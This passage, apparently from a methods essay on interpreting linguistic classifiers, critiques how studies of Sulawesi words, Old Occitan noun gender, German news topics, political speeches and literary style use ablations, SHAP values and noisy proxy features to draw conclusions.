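A cue that changes direction between datasets is another warning sign. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that more varied vocabulary was associated with deception in most of its datasets, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. In one group of datasets, no linguistic cue was significant.

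A proxy can also look important because of how the data were labelled. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that many mental-health datasets get their labels from keyword filters, so a model can score well by learning associations with particular words. If a word list for negative emotion contains some of the filter's keywords, the feature looks important because it helps the model reproduce the labelling rule.

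### Unexplained words in Sulawesi

*Phonological Fossils* (Amien and Gunawan, 2026), a study of vocabulary from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, has a similar problem with its highest-ranked feature. The island's Austronesian languages have many basic words with no known ancestor, and linguists have often suspected that these survive from languages spoken there before Austronesian speakers arrived. Amien and Gunawan tested whether a classifier could recognise such words by their sounds.

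They took 1,357 words from six languages in a database that groups words with a common ancestor. The 919 words that belong to such a group counted as inherited, and the other 438 as candidates for a different origin. The main classifier was an ensemble of 300 decision trees. Of its 27 features, 25 described the word itself, including its length, vowels, consonant clusters, glottal stops (the catch in the middle of *uh-oh*), prefixes, first letter and broad category of meaning. The other two described the language: its identity and its coverage, which is the share of its words that belong to a group in the database. These were the top five by SHAP:

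| Rank | Feature | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coverage | 0.559 |
| 2 | Word length | 0.378 |
| 3 | Meaning: action | 0.230 |
| 4 | Consonant clusters | 0.190 |
| 5 | Glottal stop | 0.188 |

Amien and Gunawan had excluded information about each word's ancestry, because a classifier given it recovered the labels and scored perfectly. But coverage comes from the same information, and it gives the classifier each language's share of candidates. In Tolaki, 75 of 209 words belong to a group, so coverage is 36% and the other 64% are candidates. In Muna, coverage is 84% and only 16% are candidates.

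Amien and Gunawan recognised the risk and retrained without coverage, then without either language feature. They scored the classifiers by AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, both with random folds and with each language in turn as the test set:

| Features | AUC, random folds | Mean AUC, one language held out |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 0.760 | 0.715 |
| Without coverage | 0.763 | 0.722 |
| Without coverage or language identity | 0.727 | 0.701 |

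Removing coverage raised the score slightly, from 0.760 to 0.763, so Amien and Gunawan conclude that the signal lies in the words' sounds and not in how well the database documents each language. The experiment doesn't support the second half of this conclusion. It shows only that coverage is redundant when the classifier also has language identity, because each language has a single coverage value. Language identity is encoded as an arbitrary whole number, which would be awkward for a linear model, but decision trees can split the numbers until each language has its own branch.

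Removing both features lowers the AUC to 0.727, a loss about five times the standard deviation across repeated runs. Language alone is also a strong predictor. Based on the study's counts, ranking the words only by language, with all the Tolaki words first and all the Muna words last, would give an AUC of about 0.68.

The claim that the words themselves contain a signal is better supported. When every test word comes from one language, the language's identity cannot separate candidates from inherited words, and the classifier without either language feature still averages 0.701. That result does not come from sound alone, because the version Amien and Gunawan call "pure phonological" still has the features for meaning, one of which ranks third by SHAP.

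Word length raises the same question. Candidates average 2.57 syllables and inherited words 2.29. Replacing the number of letters with the number of syllables moved the AUC from 0.768 to 0.769, and removing length also gave 0.769. With one language held out, the scores were 0.722, 0.728 and 0.732, in the same order. Amien and Gunawan infer that the classifier doesn't depend on length at all. But the features still included the number of vowels and the proportion of vowels, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of letters. The syllable count is also based on vowels, so it nearly duplicated the number of vowels. Testing whether the classifier depends on length would require removing all of these features together.

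To check that the classifier wasn't learning spelling conventions, Amien and Gunawan replaced letter pairs such as *ng* with single phonetic symbols. The AUC moved from 0.772 to 0.774, but only 75 of the 1,357 words had changed, so a large effect was unlikely. The result for Muna is more informative because about a quarter of its words changed. The AUC with Muna held out rose by 0.042, which suggests that the two-letter spellings had been adding noise. The baseline AUCs in these tests range from 0.760 to 0.772, a wider gap than most of the changes the tests are meant to detect.

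Reading the flagged words revealed the most instructive errors. The classifier and a separate rule-based method both wrongly flagged the words for "twenty" and "fifty". *Limampulo*, "fifty", is a compound of inherited words for "five" and "ten". It resembles a word of foreign origin because it is long and has a consonant cluster where the two parts meet. Length and consonant clusters are proxies for an unusual root, but they also occur in compounds of ordinary roots.

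Amien and Gunawan also applied the classifier to 16 other languages. The average predicted probability of being a candidate was 0.606 in eight more Sulawesi languages and 0.393 in six from western Indonesia. If that version of the classifier still included coverage as a feature, part of this difference came from the rule-based method, which had left 49.9% of the words unexplained in the first group and 28.4% in the second. Their evidence against a single lost language is separate from these problems. Among the 266 words both methods flagged, those with the same meaning in different languages were no more alike than random words.

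### Checking a proxy

The most direct check is to compare the proxy with hand annotation of a random sample, separately for each class. If the proxy's errors are random and equally common in both classes, the analyst can also estimate how well the cue itself would predict the class. In the example above, the estimate is (0.66 − 0.30) / (1 − 2 × 0.30) = 0.90.

The sample needs enough instances of the feature in question. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses automatic detectors for features of English dialects, set a standard in advance of at least 0.80 precision, with a confidence interval that stays above 0.60. In one check, human judges confirmed six of seven hits, a precision of 0.86. The detector still failed because, with so few hits, the interval extended below 0.60. With 86 correct out of 100, the interval would have run from about 0.78 to 0.91.

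Errors are also easier to accept when they are spread evenly. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of the English verb *consider*, breaks down its annotation errors by decade and type of text. The first annotation step made 14 errors in 1,454 examples, with rates between 0% and 1.52% across types of text, and the errors shifted no proportion by more than 0.11 percentage points. By contrast, the automatic annotator in *TalkTag* (2026), which marks grammatical errors in speech, had a precision of 86.0% but a recall of 75.5%, so it missed about a quarter of the grammatical errors. A linguist who used its counts to compare two groups of speakers would need to know whether it missed the same share in both.

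A second check is to replace the proxy with another measure of the same cue. The new measure should make different mistakes and should not closely duplicate a feature the classifier already has. Changing the tagger is often enough. Le Foll and Shakir cite a comparison of three taggers in which the counts for just four features differed enough to change a study's conclusions. Combining several measures can also reveal that poor measurement is lowering a score. If three proxies each have a 30% error rate and their errors are independent, a majority vote measures the cue correctly 78% of the time. In the earlier example, this would raise accuracy from 66% to 73%.

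One way to test whether a feature's content matters is to replace its values with meaningless ones. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories such as negative emotion. They added its category frequencies to speech and text embeddings to classify people by depression-related labels in five English and Chinese datasets. This changed macro-F1 by +0.002 and −0.008 in two main settings. They then shuffled the frequencies so that each person had someone else's. The genuine frequencies scored 0.008 higher than the shuffled ones in the first setting and 0.001 lower in the second, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The same procedure gave a gap of 0.082 for sentence embeddings, so it can produce larger differences. But with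 only five datasets, the main test could not have reached significance at the 5% level whatever the results. Yeh and colleagues treat the results as limited evidence of a benefit, not as proof that the categories are useless. The dictionary also recognised about 96% of the words in the two English datasets but only 72% in one of the Chinese ones, so the quality of the category measurements differs between datasets.

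The analyst can also make the proxy worse on purpose and see how the score responds. Statisticians use this idea, under the name simulation-extrapolation or SIMEX, to correct regression coefficients. In the example, the analyst reverses a random share of the proxy's values and retrains each time:

| Values reversed | Total error in the proxy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 66.0% |
| 10% | 34% | 62.8% |
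| 20% | 38% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 42% | 56.4% |

Each percentage point of error added to the proxy lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. Extending the line back to zero error gives 90%, the accuracy of the cue itself. The analyst has to annotate examples by hand to know that the proxy's error started at 30%.

The method fails once the classifier also has the second feature, which is right 75% of the time. Accuracy then stays at 75% in every row, so extending the flat line back to zero error gives 75% instead of 90%. The true line bends when the proxy's error falls below about 19%, but none of the noisier versions can show this. A score based on predicted probabilities, such as AUC, would respond more gradually. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that SIMEX works only if the analyst chooses the right curve. It also reports that very little work has been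 done on several mismeasured variables at once, which is the usual situation with linguistic features. If hand-annotated data are available, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes SIMEX as unnecessarily complicated and recommends modeling the errors directly.

Correcting for measurement error can make an estimated effect larger, but it can also reverse its sign. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) applied a version of SIMEX for categorical variables to features that software had extracted from profile photographs. Measurement error had weakened some estimated effects and changed the sign of others.

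## A worked case: predicting grammatical gender in medieval Occitan

In an Occitan study presented at a workshop in July 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues apply both checks to classifiers that combine named features with embeddings. They conclude that a noun's ending is the strongest single signal of its gender. Several of their features overlap and one is a rough proxy, which may limit how well their ablation table and SHAP plot support that conclusion.

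### How three genders became two

Latin nouns were masculine, feminine or neuter. Old Occitan, which *Modern Models, Medieval Texts* (2025) dates from the 11th to the 16th century, had largely reduced these to masculine and feminine. In *Genus Alternans in the Early History of Ibero-Romance*, Wang (2025) describes and criticises the standard explanation that neuter nouns came to sound like the other two genders. In the singular, many neuters ended in *-um*, like *pratum* "meadow", and many masculines in *-us*. When speakers stopped pronouncing the final *-m* and *-s*, the two endings merged and most neuters became masculine. The neuter plural ended in *-a*, like many feminine singulars, so speakers reinterpreted some plurals as feminine singulars. According to Wiktionary, Occitan *folha* "leaf" is feminine because it comes from *folia*, the plural of *folium*.

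Wang thinks this account is too simple. The same sound change supposedly removed the neuter in the west but left Romanian, in the east, with nouns that are masculine in the singular and feminine in the plural. Old Occitan has traces of a similar pattern, such as the feminine plural *ses vestimenta* "their clothes". Meaning may also have played a part, because nouns for things that usually come in groups, such as fruits and paired body parts, tend to keep irregular plurals.

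A linguist would therefore expect the Occitan ending to be a strong cue, with *-a* suggesting feminine. The Latin ending should be useful but ambiguous. Dictionaries list *folia* under *folium*, which has the same ending as *pratum* and doesn't show the plural that made *folha* feminine. In a sentence, articles (*lo* or *la*) and adjectives should show the gender directly. In the standard account, a noun's length and stress have no direct role.

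### Six blocks and three embeddings

For the word-level experiments, Chatterjee and colleagues grouped the named features into six blocks: letter sequences from the Latin noun, letter sequences from the Occitan noun, length and related measures, syllable counts, patterns of vowels and consonants, and estimated stress. They combined these with embeddings from one of three pretrained models: FastText, multilingual BERT (mBERT), or ByT5. mBERT splits words into pieces, while ByT5 reads single bytes, which are roughly equivalent to letters.

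The best classifier for each embedding was a neural network that reads its input in both directions and then weighs the parts with attention. Over ten folds, its average macro-F1 was 0.773 with FastText, 0.822 with mBERT and 0.811 with ByT5. Logistic regression scored 0.61 to 0.66.

To keep all the spellings of a word in one fold, the researchers must recognise variants such as *fuoc* and *foc* for "fire" (Schöffel and Garces Arias, 2026, *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs*). When Chatterjee and colleagues built the dataset, they matched two forms if their similarity was at least 0.85, with spelling making up 70% of the score and embeddings 30%. *Fuoc* and *foc* differ by one letter out of four, so their spelling similarity is 0.75 and their total cannot exceed 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.825. Unless the dictionary already listed them, such short variants may be missing from the data, or may count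 as separate words and end up in different folds.

### The ablation table

The researchers removed one block at a time from the best classifier for each embedding. These were the drops in macro-F1:

| Block removed | FastText | mBERT | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letter sequences | 0.0128 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| Length and related measures | 0.0094 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| Occitan letter sequences | 0.0067 | 0.0055 | 0.0071 |
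| Syllable counts | 0.0067 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 |
| Vowel and consonant patterns | 0.0024 | 0.0004 | 0.0015 |
| Stress | −0.0012 | −0.0015 | −0.0017 |

Removing the Latin letter sequences hurts performance most with every embedding. Removing length has the second-largest effect, although with mBERT it is only 0.0001 larger than the effect of removing the Occitan letter sequences. With FastText, removing the Occitan sequences has the same effect as removing syllable counts. Removing stress slightly improves all three classifiers.

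With mBERT, removing the block of Latin letter sequences lowers macro-F1 from 0.8224 to 0.8092, a drop of 1.3 points, or 1.6% of the starting score. The drops for the Occitan block are about half as large. The researchers write that Latin and Occitan letter sequences, especially suffixes, produce drops of 1.6 to 1.8 macro-F1 points, but those figures are percentages of the starting score and apply only to the Latin block.

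The table can't isolate the effect of suffixes either, because both letter-sequence blocks contain the beginnings of words as well as their endings. Beginnings could help the classifier recognise related nouns that share a gender, so part of the 0.013 may come from them.

Word length may partly substitute for the ending. In Catalan, a close relative of Occitan, Latin *pratum* lost its whole ending and became *prat*, while *folia* kept its final vowel and became *fulla*. If Occitan nouns changed in the same way, comparing the lengths of the Latin and Occitan forms would help show which nouns had kept a vowel. That would explain why length comes second even though it has no role in the standard account.

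All six drops are small. For mBERT they sum to 0.026, while the full classifier scores 0.42 above a baseline that always predicts "masculine". Removing any single block therefore leaves nearly all of that advantage.

### Whether the drops are larger than noise

Chatterjee and colleagues report no paired test for the drops. The standard deviation of macro-F1 across folds is 0.024 to 0.039, which is larger than any drop in the table, but paired differences usually vary much less.

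The averages can be used to calculate how consistent the paired differences would have to be for a significant result. For mBERT's Latin drop to pass an ordinary paired test at the 5% level, the ten differences would need a standard deviation below about 0.018, or 0.013 with the correction for overlapping training sets. For the stress result, the limits are 0.002 and 0.0014. The dataset has 4,444 examples, or about 444 per fold, so one changed prediction moves a fold's accuracy by 0.0023. Differences between neural networks are very unlikely to be consistent enough for the stress result to pass.

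The study also uses a single random seed, and a separate comparison of mBERT and ByT5 suggests that scores may vary considerably between runs. With the same kind of network and the same folds, the researchers pooled all 4,444 predictions and got a macro-F1 of 0.761 for mBERT and 0.721 for ByT5. These scores are 0.062 and 0.089 below the averages over folds, and the gaps are about five and six times the Latin drops. Pooling alone should make little difference when the folds are this large and have similar shares of each gender, so the two sets of scores may well come from different runs or settings.

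The best evidence for the ranking is that the order of the blocks is nearly the same for all three embeddings, which would be unlikely if the drops were pure noise. But the three experiments share the same nouns, folds and seed, so their agreement is weaker evidence that another sample of nouns would give the same order. The three negative results for stress are less convincing, since even the results of three independent experiments would all have the same sign one time in four by chance.

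### What the embeddings still contain

The embeddings can partly replace the letter sequences. In one of the study's preliminary tests, a linear classifier that received only the embeddings of the Latin and Occitan nouns and the noun's Latin gender reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 with mBERT, 0.71 with ByT5 and 0.58 with FastText.

The drop from removing the Latin block is smallest with FastText, which did worst in this test. If the embeddings were the main reason for the small drops, one would expect larger drops there. Overlap among the named features may matter just as much, since an Occitan noun often shares many letters with its Latin source. The table can't separate the two explanations because no run removes the Latin and Occitan blocks together.

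The Latin gender in that test can help a classifier only if some of the nouns were not neuter in Latin. Nouns that were already masculine or feminine usually kept their gender, so separate scores for the former neuters would show how well the classifiers predict the change the study is about.

### The stress proxy

After Chatterjee and colleagues removed their stress estimate, the classifier could still largely infer it from the syllable counts and the patterns of vowels and consonants. Performance should therefore barely drop, whether or not real stress helped to predict gender.

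The researchers suggest that the stress feature adds mild noise. That is possible, but an improvement of 0.0012 to 0.0017 is too small to establish it. Even if the feature adds noise, the rule that estimates stress may be inaccurate, which would leave open whether the position of the stress matters.

### The SHAP plot

The SHAP evidence is a plot of feature attributions for the best word-level classifier. Chatterjee and colleagues describe it as broadly consistent with the ablation, since suffixes and length dominate. They don't compare the two rankings numerically. They also say the pattern holds across the embeddings, although the plot covers only one classifier.

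The plot adds evidence about suffixes because it shows individual features, while the ablation shows only whole blocks. But a visual impression of many features is hard to compare with the ablation's six drops in macro-F1.

Stress occasionally gets a noticeable SHAP value, even though removing it never lowers the score. This could easily happen if stress is redundant with the syllable features, so the researchers are right to treat the stress attributions with caution.

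A numerical comparison would need one SHAP value per block and would still be coarse. With six blocks, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so even two fairly similar rankings could fall short of significance.

### Adding the sentence

The researchers also tested how much the surrounding sentence helps. All three models in this experiment use mBERT. The first receives the Occitan noun, the Latin noun and the Latin gender, but none of the six blocks. The second also receives the sentence. The third receives the sentence with a placeholder where the noun was. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three folds:

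| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.808 ± 0.154 | 0.665 ± 0.108 |
| With the sentence | 0.979 ± 0.012 | 0.929 ± 0.034 |
| With the sentence, noun masked | 0.977 ± 0.008 | 0.902 ± 0.097 |

One example begins *aquill ome qui tenunt uera fe*, "those men who hold the true faith". The model without context labels *ome* as feminine, while the model with context correctly labels it as masculine. The attributions for the correct prediction include *aquill* "those", which agrees with the noun. The model without context evidently made too little use here of the noun's meaning, "man", which a linguist might have expected to be enough to predict the gender.

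Chatterjee and colleagues say that the fall from 0.929 to 0.902 when the noun is masked is consistent with the noun's form providing most of the information about gender. Taken at face value, the scores suggest the opposite, since adding the sentence gains 0.264 and masking the noun loses only 0.027. That loss is also small compared with the variation between folds. The masked model did better than the unmasked one on another of the study's measures, raising the average log-probability of the correct gender by 0.340 over the word-only model, compared with 0.294 for the unmasked model.

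Neither interpretation is safe, because the masked model still receives the noun. The placeholder hides it in the sentence, but the study's list of inputs also includes a separate field with the Occitan word, the Latin noun and the Latin gender. The model that scored 0.902 therefore had one copy of the noun instead of two.

Similarly, some of the 0.264 gain attributed to context may come from extra training, because the two sentence models adjust mBERT's weights while the word-only model keeps them fixed.

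The word-only model is also a weak baseline. An accuracy of 0.979 with a macro-F1 of 0.929 suggests that one gender is rare in the sentence data, probably less than a tenth of the examples. If so, a model that always chose the other gender would be right more than 90% of the time, compared with 81% for the word-only model. Context very probably helps, since articles and adjectives agree with the noun, but this comparison may exaggerate how much.

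In a further ablation, the researchers removed the Latin noun and its gender from the inputs to the model that uses the sentence. Macro-F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.879, so the Occitan noun and its sentence are enough for a fairly high score.

### Masking one part of speech at a time

To find out which words in the sentence matter, Chatterjee and colleagues masked one word at a time and recorded how far the trained model's confidence in the correct gender fell. They then averaged these drops by part of speech. A negative value means confidence rose.

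| Part of speech | Mean fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Noun | 0.0026 |
| Determiner | 0.0010 |
| Adjective | 0.0003 |
| Punctuation | −0.0001 |
| Pronoun | −0.0002 |
| Verb | −0.0003 |
| Preposition | −0.0007 |
| Coordinating conjunction | −0.0010 |

The top three are the words a linguist would expect, but their effects are tiny. Context as a whole raised the probability of the correct gender by about 0.28, while masking a determiner lowered it by 0.001 on average. This may be partly because an article and an adjective often show the same gender, so the model can use one when the other is missing. The average also includes determiners that belong to other nouns in the sentence, and the model still receives the target noun in a separate field.

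Conjunctions provide an unplanned control because words such as "and" have no gender. Masking them changes the model's confidence by as much as masking determiners does, but in the opposite direction, so a change of 0.001 can occur without any loss of gender information. The determiner result has the expected sign, but alone it is weak evidence that the model relies on articles.

The effects of nouns, determiners and adjectives all have *p*-values below 0.0001, largely because each average covers at least 24,000 observations. The test treats the observations as independent, although they come from a small collection of texts in which the same nouns recur. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the effects as stable but modest.

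The part-of-speech labels are another source of error. The automatic tagger was right on only 71% of the 60,000 words that the researchers annotated by hand. Its accuracy was 70% for nouns and lowest for adjectives. Each row of the table therefore mixes the effects of several parts of speech, as in the earlier calculation for mislabelled categories, and the figure of 0.0003 may understate how much adjectives matter.

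The same tags affect the study's analysis of 294 errors by one of its models. The researchers trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict where the errors occurred, then used SHAP to explain its predictions. Each of the five most important features was the proportion of one part of speech in the sentence. The researchers conclude that the model makes more errors when few words agree with the noun. This makes linguistic sense, but the ensemble had an AUC of only 0.62. The SHAP values also describe how the ensemble predicts errors, which may differ from why the gender classifier made them.

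### Runs that would settle the doubtful points

The easiest improvement is to calculate a confidence interval for each ablation drop, which requires no new features. Chatterjee and colleagues already compared mBERT with ByT5 by repeatedly resampling their predictions, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.054 for the difference in macro-F1. The same method would work for the ablations, but resampling whole dictionary words would be better, because a classifier tends to get different spellings of one noun right or wrong together. Repeating each ablation with several seeds would show how much of the drop comes from training noise.

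The researchers could test the claim about suffixes by splitting the letter sequences into beginnings and endings, then removing the Latin and Occitan endings separately and together. They would also need to cut the endings off both nouns before computing the embeddings and the other features. Cutting the same number of letters from the beginnings would provide a control. If removing the endings lowered the classifier's performance much more than removing the beginnings, the conclusion about suffixes would be far better supported.

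Testing the stress cue would take two runs. The first would remove the stress estimate, the syllable counts, and the vowel and consonant patterns together, then restore only the estimate to see whether it helps. The second would replace the estimate with stress positions that a specialist had checked. If those didn't help either, the researchers would have a reason to doubt the cue as well as the rule that estimates it.

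For the sentence experiments, the three models should have the same design and training, and the masked model should not receive the noun or its Latin source anywhere in its input. Masking the article and all the agreeing adjectives together would show how much the model depends on agreement. Masking an equal number of unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from damaging the sentence.

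More accurate part-of-speech tagging is already possible. On a 14th-century Occitan manuscript, Schöffel and Garces Arias raised tagging accuracy from 68.0% with a standard tagger to 89.7% with a language model they trained on medieval Occitan, Catalan and French. F1 rose from 76 to 89 for nouns and from 74 to 88 for determiners, but only from 65 to 74 for adjectives. The training and test words came from the same manuscript, so accuracy on other texts could be lower. A rerun would still need a hand-checked sample of adjectives.

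The researchers also need to know which words agree with which noun. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* describes an Old Occitan corpus of roughly 75,000 words. Its gender labels would be little help, since only two determiners have one, but its grammatical annotation links articles and adjectives to the nouns they modify. The researchers could rerun the test on those sentences, masking the target noun's article and leaving the other articles in place.

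## Finding the cues in a classifier that reads raw text

Chatterjee and colleagues could delete a cue from their word-level classifiers because each group of named features had its own columns. A network that takes only running text as input has no column for "past tense" or "first-person pronoun". Such a network is usually a pretrained language model, such as BERT, that researchers have *fine-tuned* (trained further on labelled examples). Its input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. SHAP can score every token, but a cue may be part of a word or span several words, so the analyst has to combine the scores to match the cue.

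### From word pieces to linguistic categories

Suppose a network classifies sentences as past, present or future. For *Yesterday she unfastened the gate*, it gives "past" a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.45 when every token is masked. SHAP divides the difference of 0.50 among seven tokens:

| *Yesterday* | *she* | *un-* | *-fasten-* | *-ed* | *the* | *gate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

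The analyst first merges the three pieces of the verb. Their sum is 0.30 and their average is 0.10, so the verb ranks above *yesterday* by the sum and below it by the average. The sum suits SHAP better because the word values still add up to 0.50. Averaging also makes the result depend on how the network splits words. If *walked* were a single token with a value of 0.30, averaging would make it look three times as important as *unfastened*.

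Summing the values of a word's pieces favours long and rare words if the analyst takes absolute values before adding. Networks split these words into more pieces, and every piece then adds to the total, even if its value is only noise. In the example, adding absolute values gives the verb 0.36 instead of 0.30. It is better to add the signed values first, or to mask all the pieces of a word together so that the word has only one value.

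The values also depend on what replaces a missing token. BERT was pretrained largely to predict the words behind a special mask token, so if *unfastened* is masked, the network may partly recover it from the context. Deleting the word leaves no gap to fill but makes the sentence ungrammatical, and inserting a random word can add a false cue, such as *tomorrow* in place of *yesterday*. Computing the values with two different replacements shows how much this choice matters.

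Next, the analyst assigns the words to categories by hand, with a tagger, or from a word list. Some cues don't fit this step. The passive *was written* needs two words, and *was* has many other uses. Text length isn't a property of any single token. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish French opinion articles from French news articles. The opinion articles averaged 705 tokens and the news articles 360. A network could use some of that difference, but highlighted words couldn't show it.

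The last step is to compare categories, where sums and averages can again give very different results. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) calculated Shapley values for a network that identifies the author and genre of a novel. The words with the highest averages were mostly rare ones, including names such as *Poirot* and *Carmilla*. Very common words such as *and*, *the* and *of* had the highest sums, and neither list revealed much about style.

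Comparing a category's share of the high-scoring words with its share of the text is more useful. If past-tense verbs make up 5% of the text but 15% of the high-scoring words, they are over-represented by a factor of three. The analyst can also correct for word length by comparing these verbs with other words that the network splits into the same number of pieces.

### Topics in German newspaper articles

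In *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, Beyer and Frassinelli (2025) compared shares in this way. They fine-tuned a German BERT to sort newspaper articles into eight topics, such as politics, crime and sport. The 3,642 articles came from a hand-annotated corpus, so they didn't need a tagger for most linguistic categories. They divided the articles into 6,674 passages of about 500 tokens. The average F1 was 0.72, and accuracy ranged from 59% for the environment to 90% for sport.

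They scored the tokens with Kernel SHAP and kept the top 10% of those with positive values, using only passages that the network had classified correctly. These were some of the differences from the corpus as a whole:

| Category | Over-represented in | Under-represented in |
|---|---|---|
| Names | All topics except environment | – |
| Numerals | Politics, conflicts abroad, economy, crime | – |
| Nominative nouns | Politics, conflicts abroad | – |
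| Accusative nouns | – | Politics, conflicts abroad, miscellaneous |
| Subjunctive verbs | – | Politics, miscellaneous, economy, crime |
| Relative clauses | – | Most topics |

The result for names is the most convincing, because names are above the 95% interval in seven of the eight topics, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. With eleven part-of-speech groups and eight topics, there are 88 comparisons, and about four would fall outside the interval by chance. Some of the isolated results, such as the one for plural nouns in environmental articles, could therefore easily be false alarms.

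Beyer and Frassinelli call the under-represented categories negative predictors, which is too strong. The comparison shows only that subjunctive verbs are rare among the tokens that most strongly support the right topic. Subjunctives may have values near zero, since a verb's mood is weak evidence of whether an article is about crime. To show that subjunctives count against a topic, the researchers would need the negative values they left out.

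The preference for nominative over accusative nouns is harder to explain because the two cases often look the same in German. Beyer and Frassinelli suggest that the network distinguishes subjects from objects. Other measures partly support this. Objects were under-represented in several topics, but subjects were over-represented under only one of two annotation schemes.

The researchers also tested whether high-scoring words tend to be grammatically linked, as an adjective is to its noun. Of the 46,043 selected words, 5,360 depended on another selected word, compared with about 1,392 expected if the words had been scattered at random over the corpus. That estimate is somewhat too low, because the selected words could come only from correctly classified passages. If those passages make up about 71% of the corpus, as the accuracies suggest, the expected number rises to roughly 1,950. Linked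 words also tend to be close together, and many names consist of two linked words. A stricter test would compare linked and unlinked words at the same distance, as Singhvi and colleagues did for GPT-2 and BERT.

To look for cues in meaning, Beyer and Frassinelli used GermaNet, a database of relations between German words. They took pairs of high-scoring nouns and found the closest general term that covers both, as *animal* covers *dog* and *horse*. They then judged by hand which of the top 20 general terms for each topic were related to it. Sport had seven related terms and culture had five, but no other topic had more than one. The network also classified sport and culture best, even though sport makes up only 5% of the passages. A distinctive vocabulary probably helped, but the researchers knew the topic when they judged the terms. It would be better evidence if judges could match the terms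 to the right topics without being told them.

### Political speeches and interviews without names

Names are strong clues to a topic, but a linguist might hope that a network distinguishes kinds of discourse by their grammar. Reyes (2026), in *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, tested this on 1,089 American political texts. Earlier research suggested that speeches would have more nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as *globalization*) and that interviews would have more interjections, personal pronouns, modal verbs and discourse markers such as *so* and *however*.

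Reyes first measured ten features with a tagger, a parser and word lists, then trained a logistic regression on the frequencies of five of them. The model classified 89.0% of the test texts correctly. Interjections and modal verbs clearly predicted interviews, and nominalizations more weakly predicted speeches. The other two features, pronouns and discourse markers, had no significant effect.

Reyes then fine-tuned BERT on passages of 450 to 512 tokens, and it got 98.1% of 468 test passages right. For a second network, software replaced names, dates and numbers with labels for their type, such as "person" or "date". That network got 97.4% right, only three fewer passages, so names are hardly necessary for this task. As with any retraining, the result doesn't show how much the first network relied on names.

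To compare the two networks, Reyes averaged the absolute SHAP values of the tokens on each feature's word list, separately for speeches and interviews. Passive voice dropped out because SHAP scores single tokens. The means below are negative because they are on a logarithmic scale, and higher means indicate larger SHAP values:

| Feature | With names: speeches / interviews | *p* | Anonymized: speeches / interviews | *p* |
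|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalizations | −1.79 / −1.38 | <0.001 | −1.20 / −1.12 | 0.516 |
| Discourse markers | −3.04 / −2.23 | <0.001 | −2.38 / −2.39 | 0.971 |
| Personal pronouns | −3.64 / −3.29 | 0.001 | −3.39 / −3.15 | 0.026 |
| Interjections | −4.26 / −3.34 | 0.008 | −3.60 / −3.18 | 0.277 |

All four differences between speeches and interviews were significant in the network trained with names, but only the pronoun difference was significant after anonymization. Reyes takes this as a sign that the anonymized network was less sensitive to these features.

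The test can't support that conclusion, because it measures whether a feature has larger SHAP values in one class than in the other. A cue that affects both classes strongly and equally would fail it. Discourse markers in the anonymized network have almost identical mean SHAP values in the two classes, but this doesn't make their influence small. Seven of the eight means are higher after anonymization. If the two networks' scales are comparable, the features became more influential overall, as Reyes had expected.

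Anonymization also left much of the subject matter in place. The highest-scoring tokens in speeches after anonymization included *contra* and *ceptive*. Reyes suggests that the network had begun to rely more on fragments of words, although the average token length didn't change significantly. The two fragments almost certainly come from *contraceptive*, and merging them would have revealed a political theme unrelated to names or to the grammar of speeches.

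A network may also have classified some passages by recognising the subject of the speech they came from. The full set of 4,670 passages came from the same 1,089 texts, so passages from one speech may have been in both the training and test sets.

### Removing elements of literary style

An analyst can change the text and measure the effect on accuracy instead of interpreting scores. Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned networks to identify which of 27 novelists wrote a sentence of 20 to 50 words, or which of five genres it came from. They then tested the networks, without retraining them, on altered sentences from novels that were not in the training data. The two largest networks were Llama-3, with eight billion parameters, and Flan-T5-XL, with three billion.

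| Change to the sentences | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Capitals removed | Slight fall for authors, little change or a gain for genres |
| Punctuation removed | Slight fall for authors, little change or a gain for genres |
| Names masked | Average fall of 9.28% for Llama-3 and 4.02% for Flan-T5-XL |
| Function words masked | One of the two largest falls from a single change |
| Word order shuffled | One of the two largest falls; Flan-T5-XL did worse than a classifier that ignores word order |

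The pattern for capitals and punctuation makes sense, since a novelist may use semicolons in a way that other writers in the genre don't. Names have a small effect in a test on unseen novels because most characters appear in only one book.

Function words, such as *the* and *she*, have a large effect on accuracy, but they are no more important than other words. Masking them removes a large part of every sentence, and when Hicke and Mimno masked the same number of random words instead, accuracy was even lower, by about 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5-XL. Without this control, the experiment would have suggested that function words are especially important, in line with a long tradition of identifying authors by them.

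The number of masked words also explains most of the differences between types of function word. For author identification, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9. Pronouns still had the largest effect of any type on Flan-T5-XL in both tasks, so they may be a real cue to style.

Llama-3 had apparently memorized some of the novels, which complicates the interpretation. Before fine-tuning, it could name the author of 33% of the sentences in the author dataset, compared with 0.01% for Flan-T5-XL. Masking a few words may prevent a network from recognizing a memorized sentence, and accuracy would then fall even if those words had nothing to do with the author's style.

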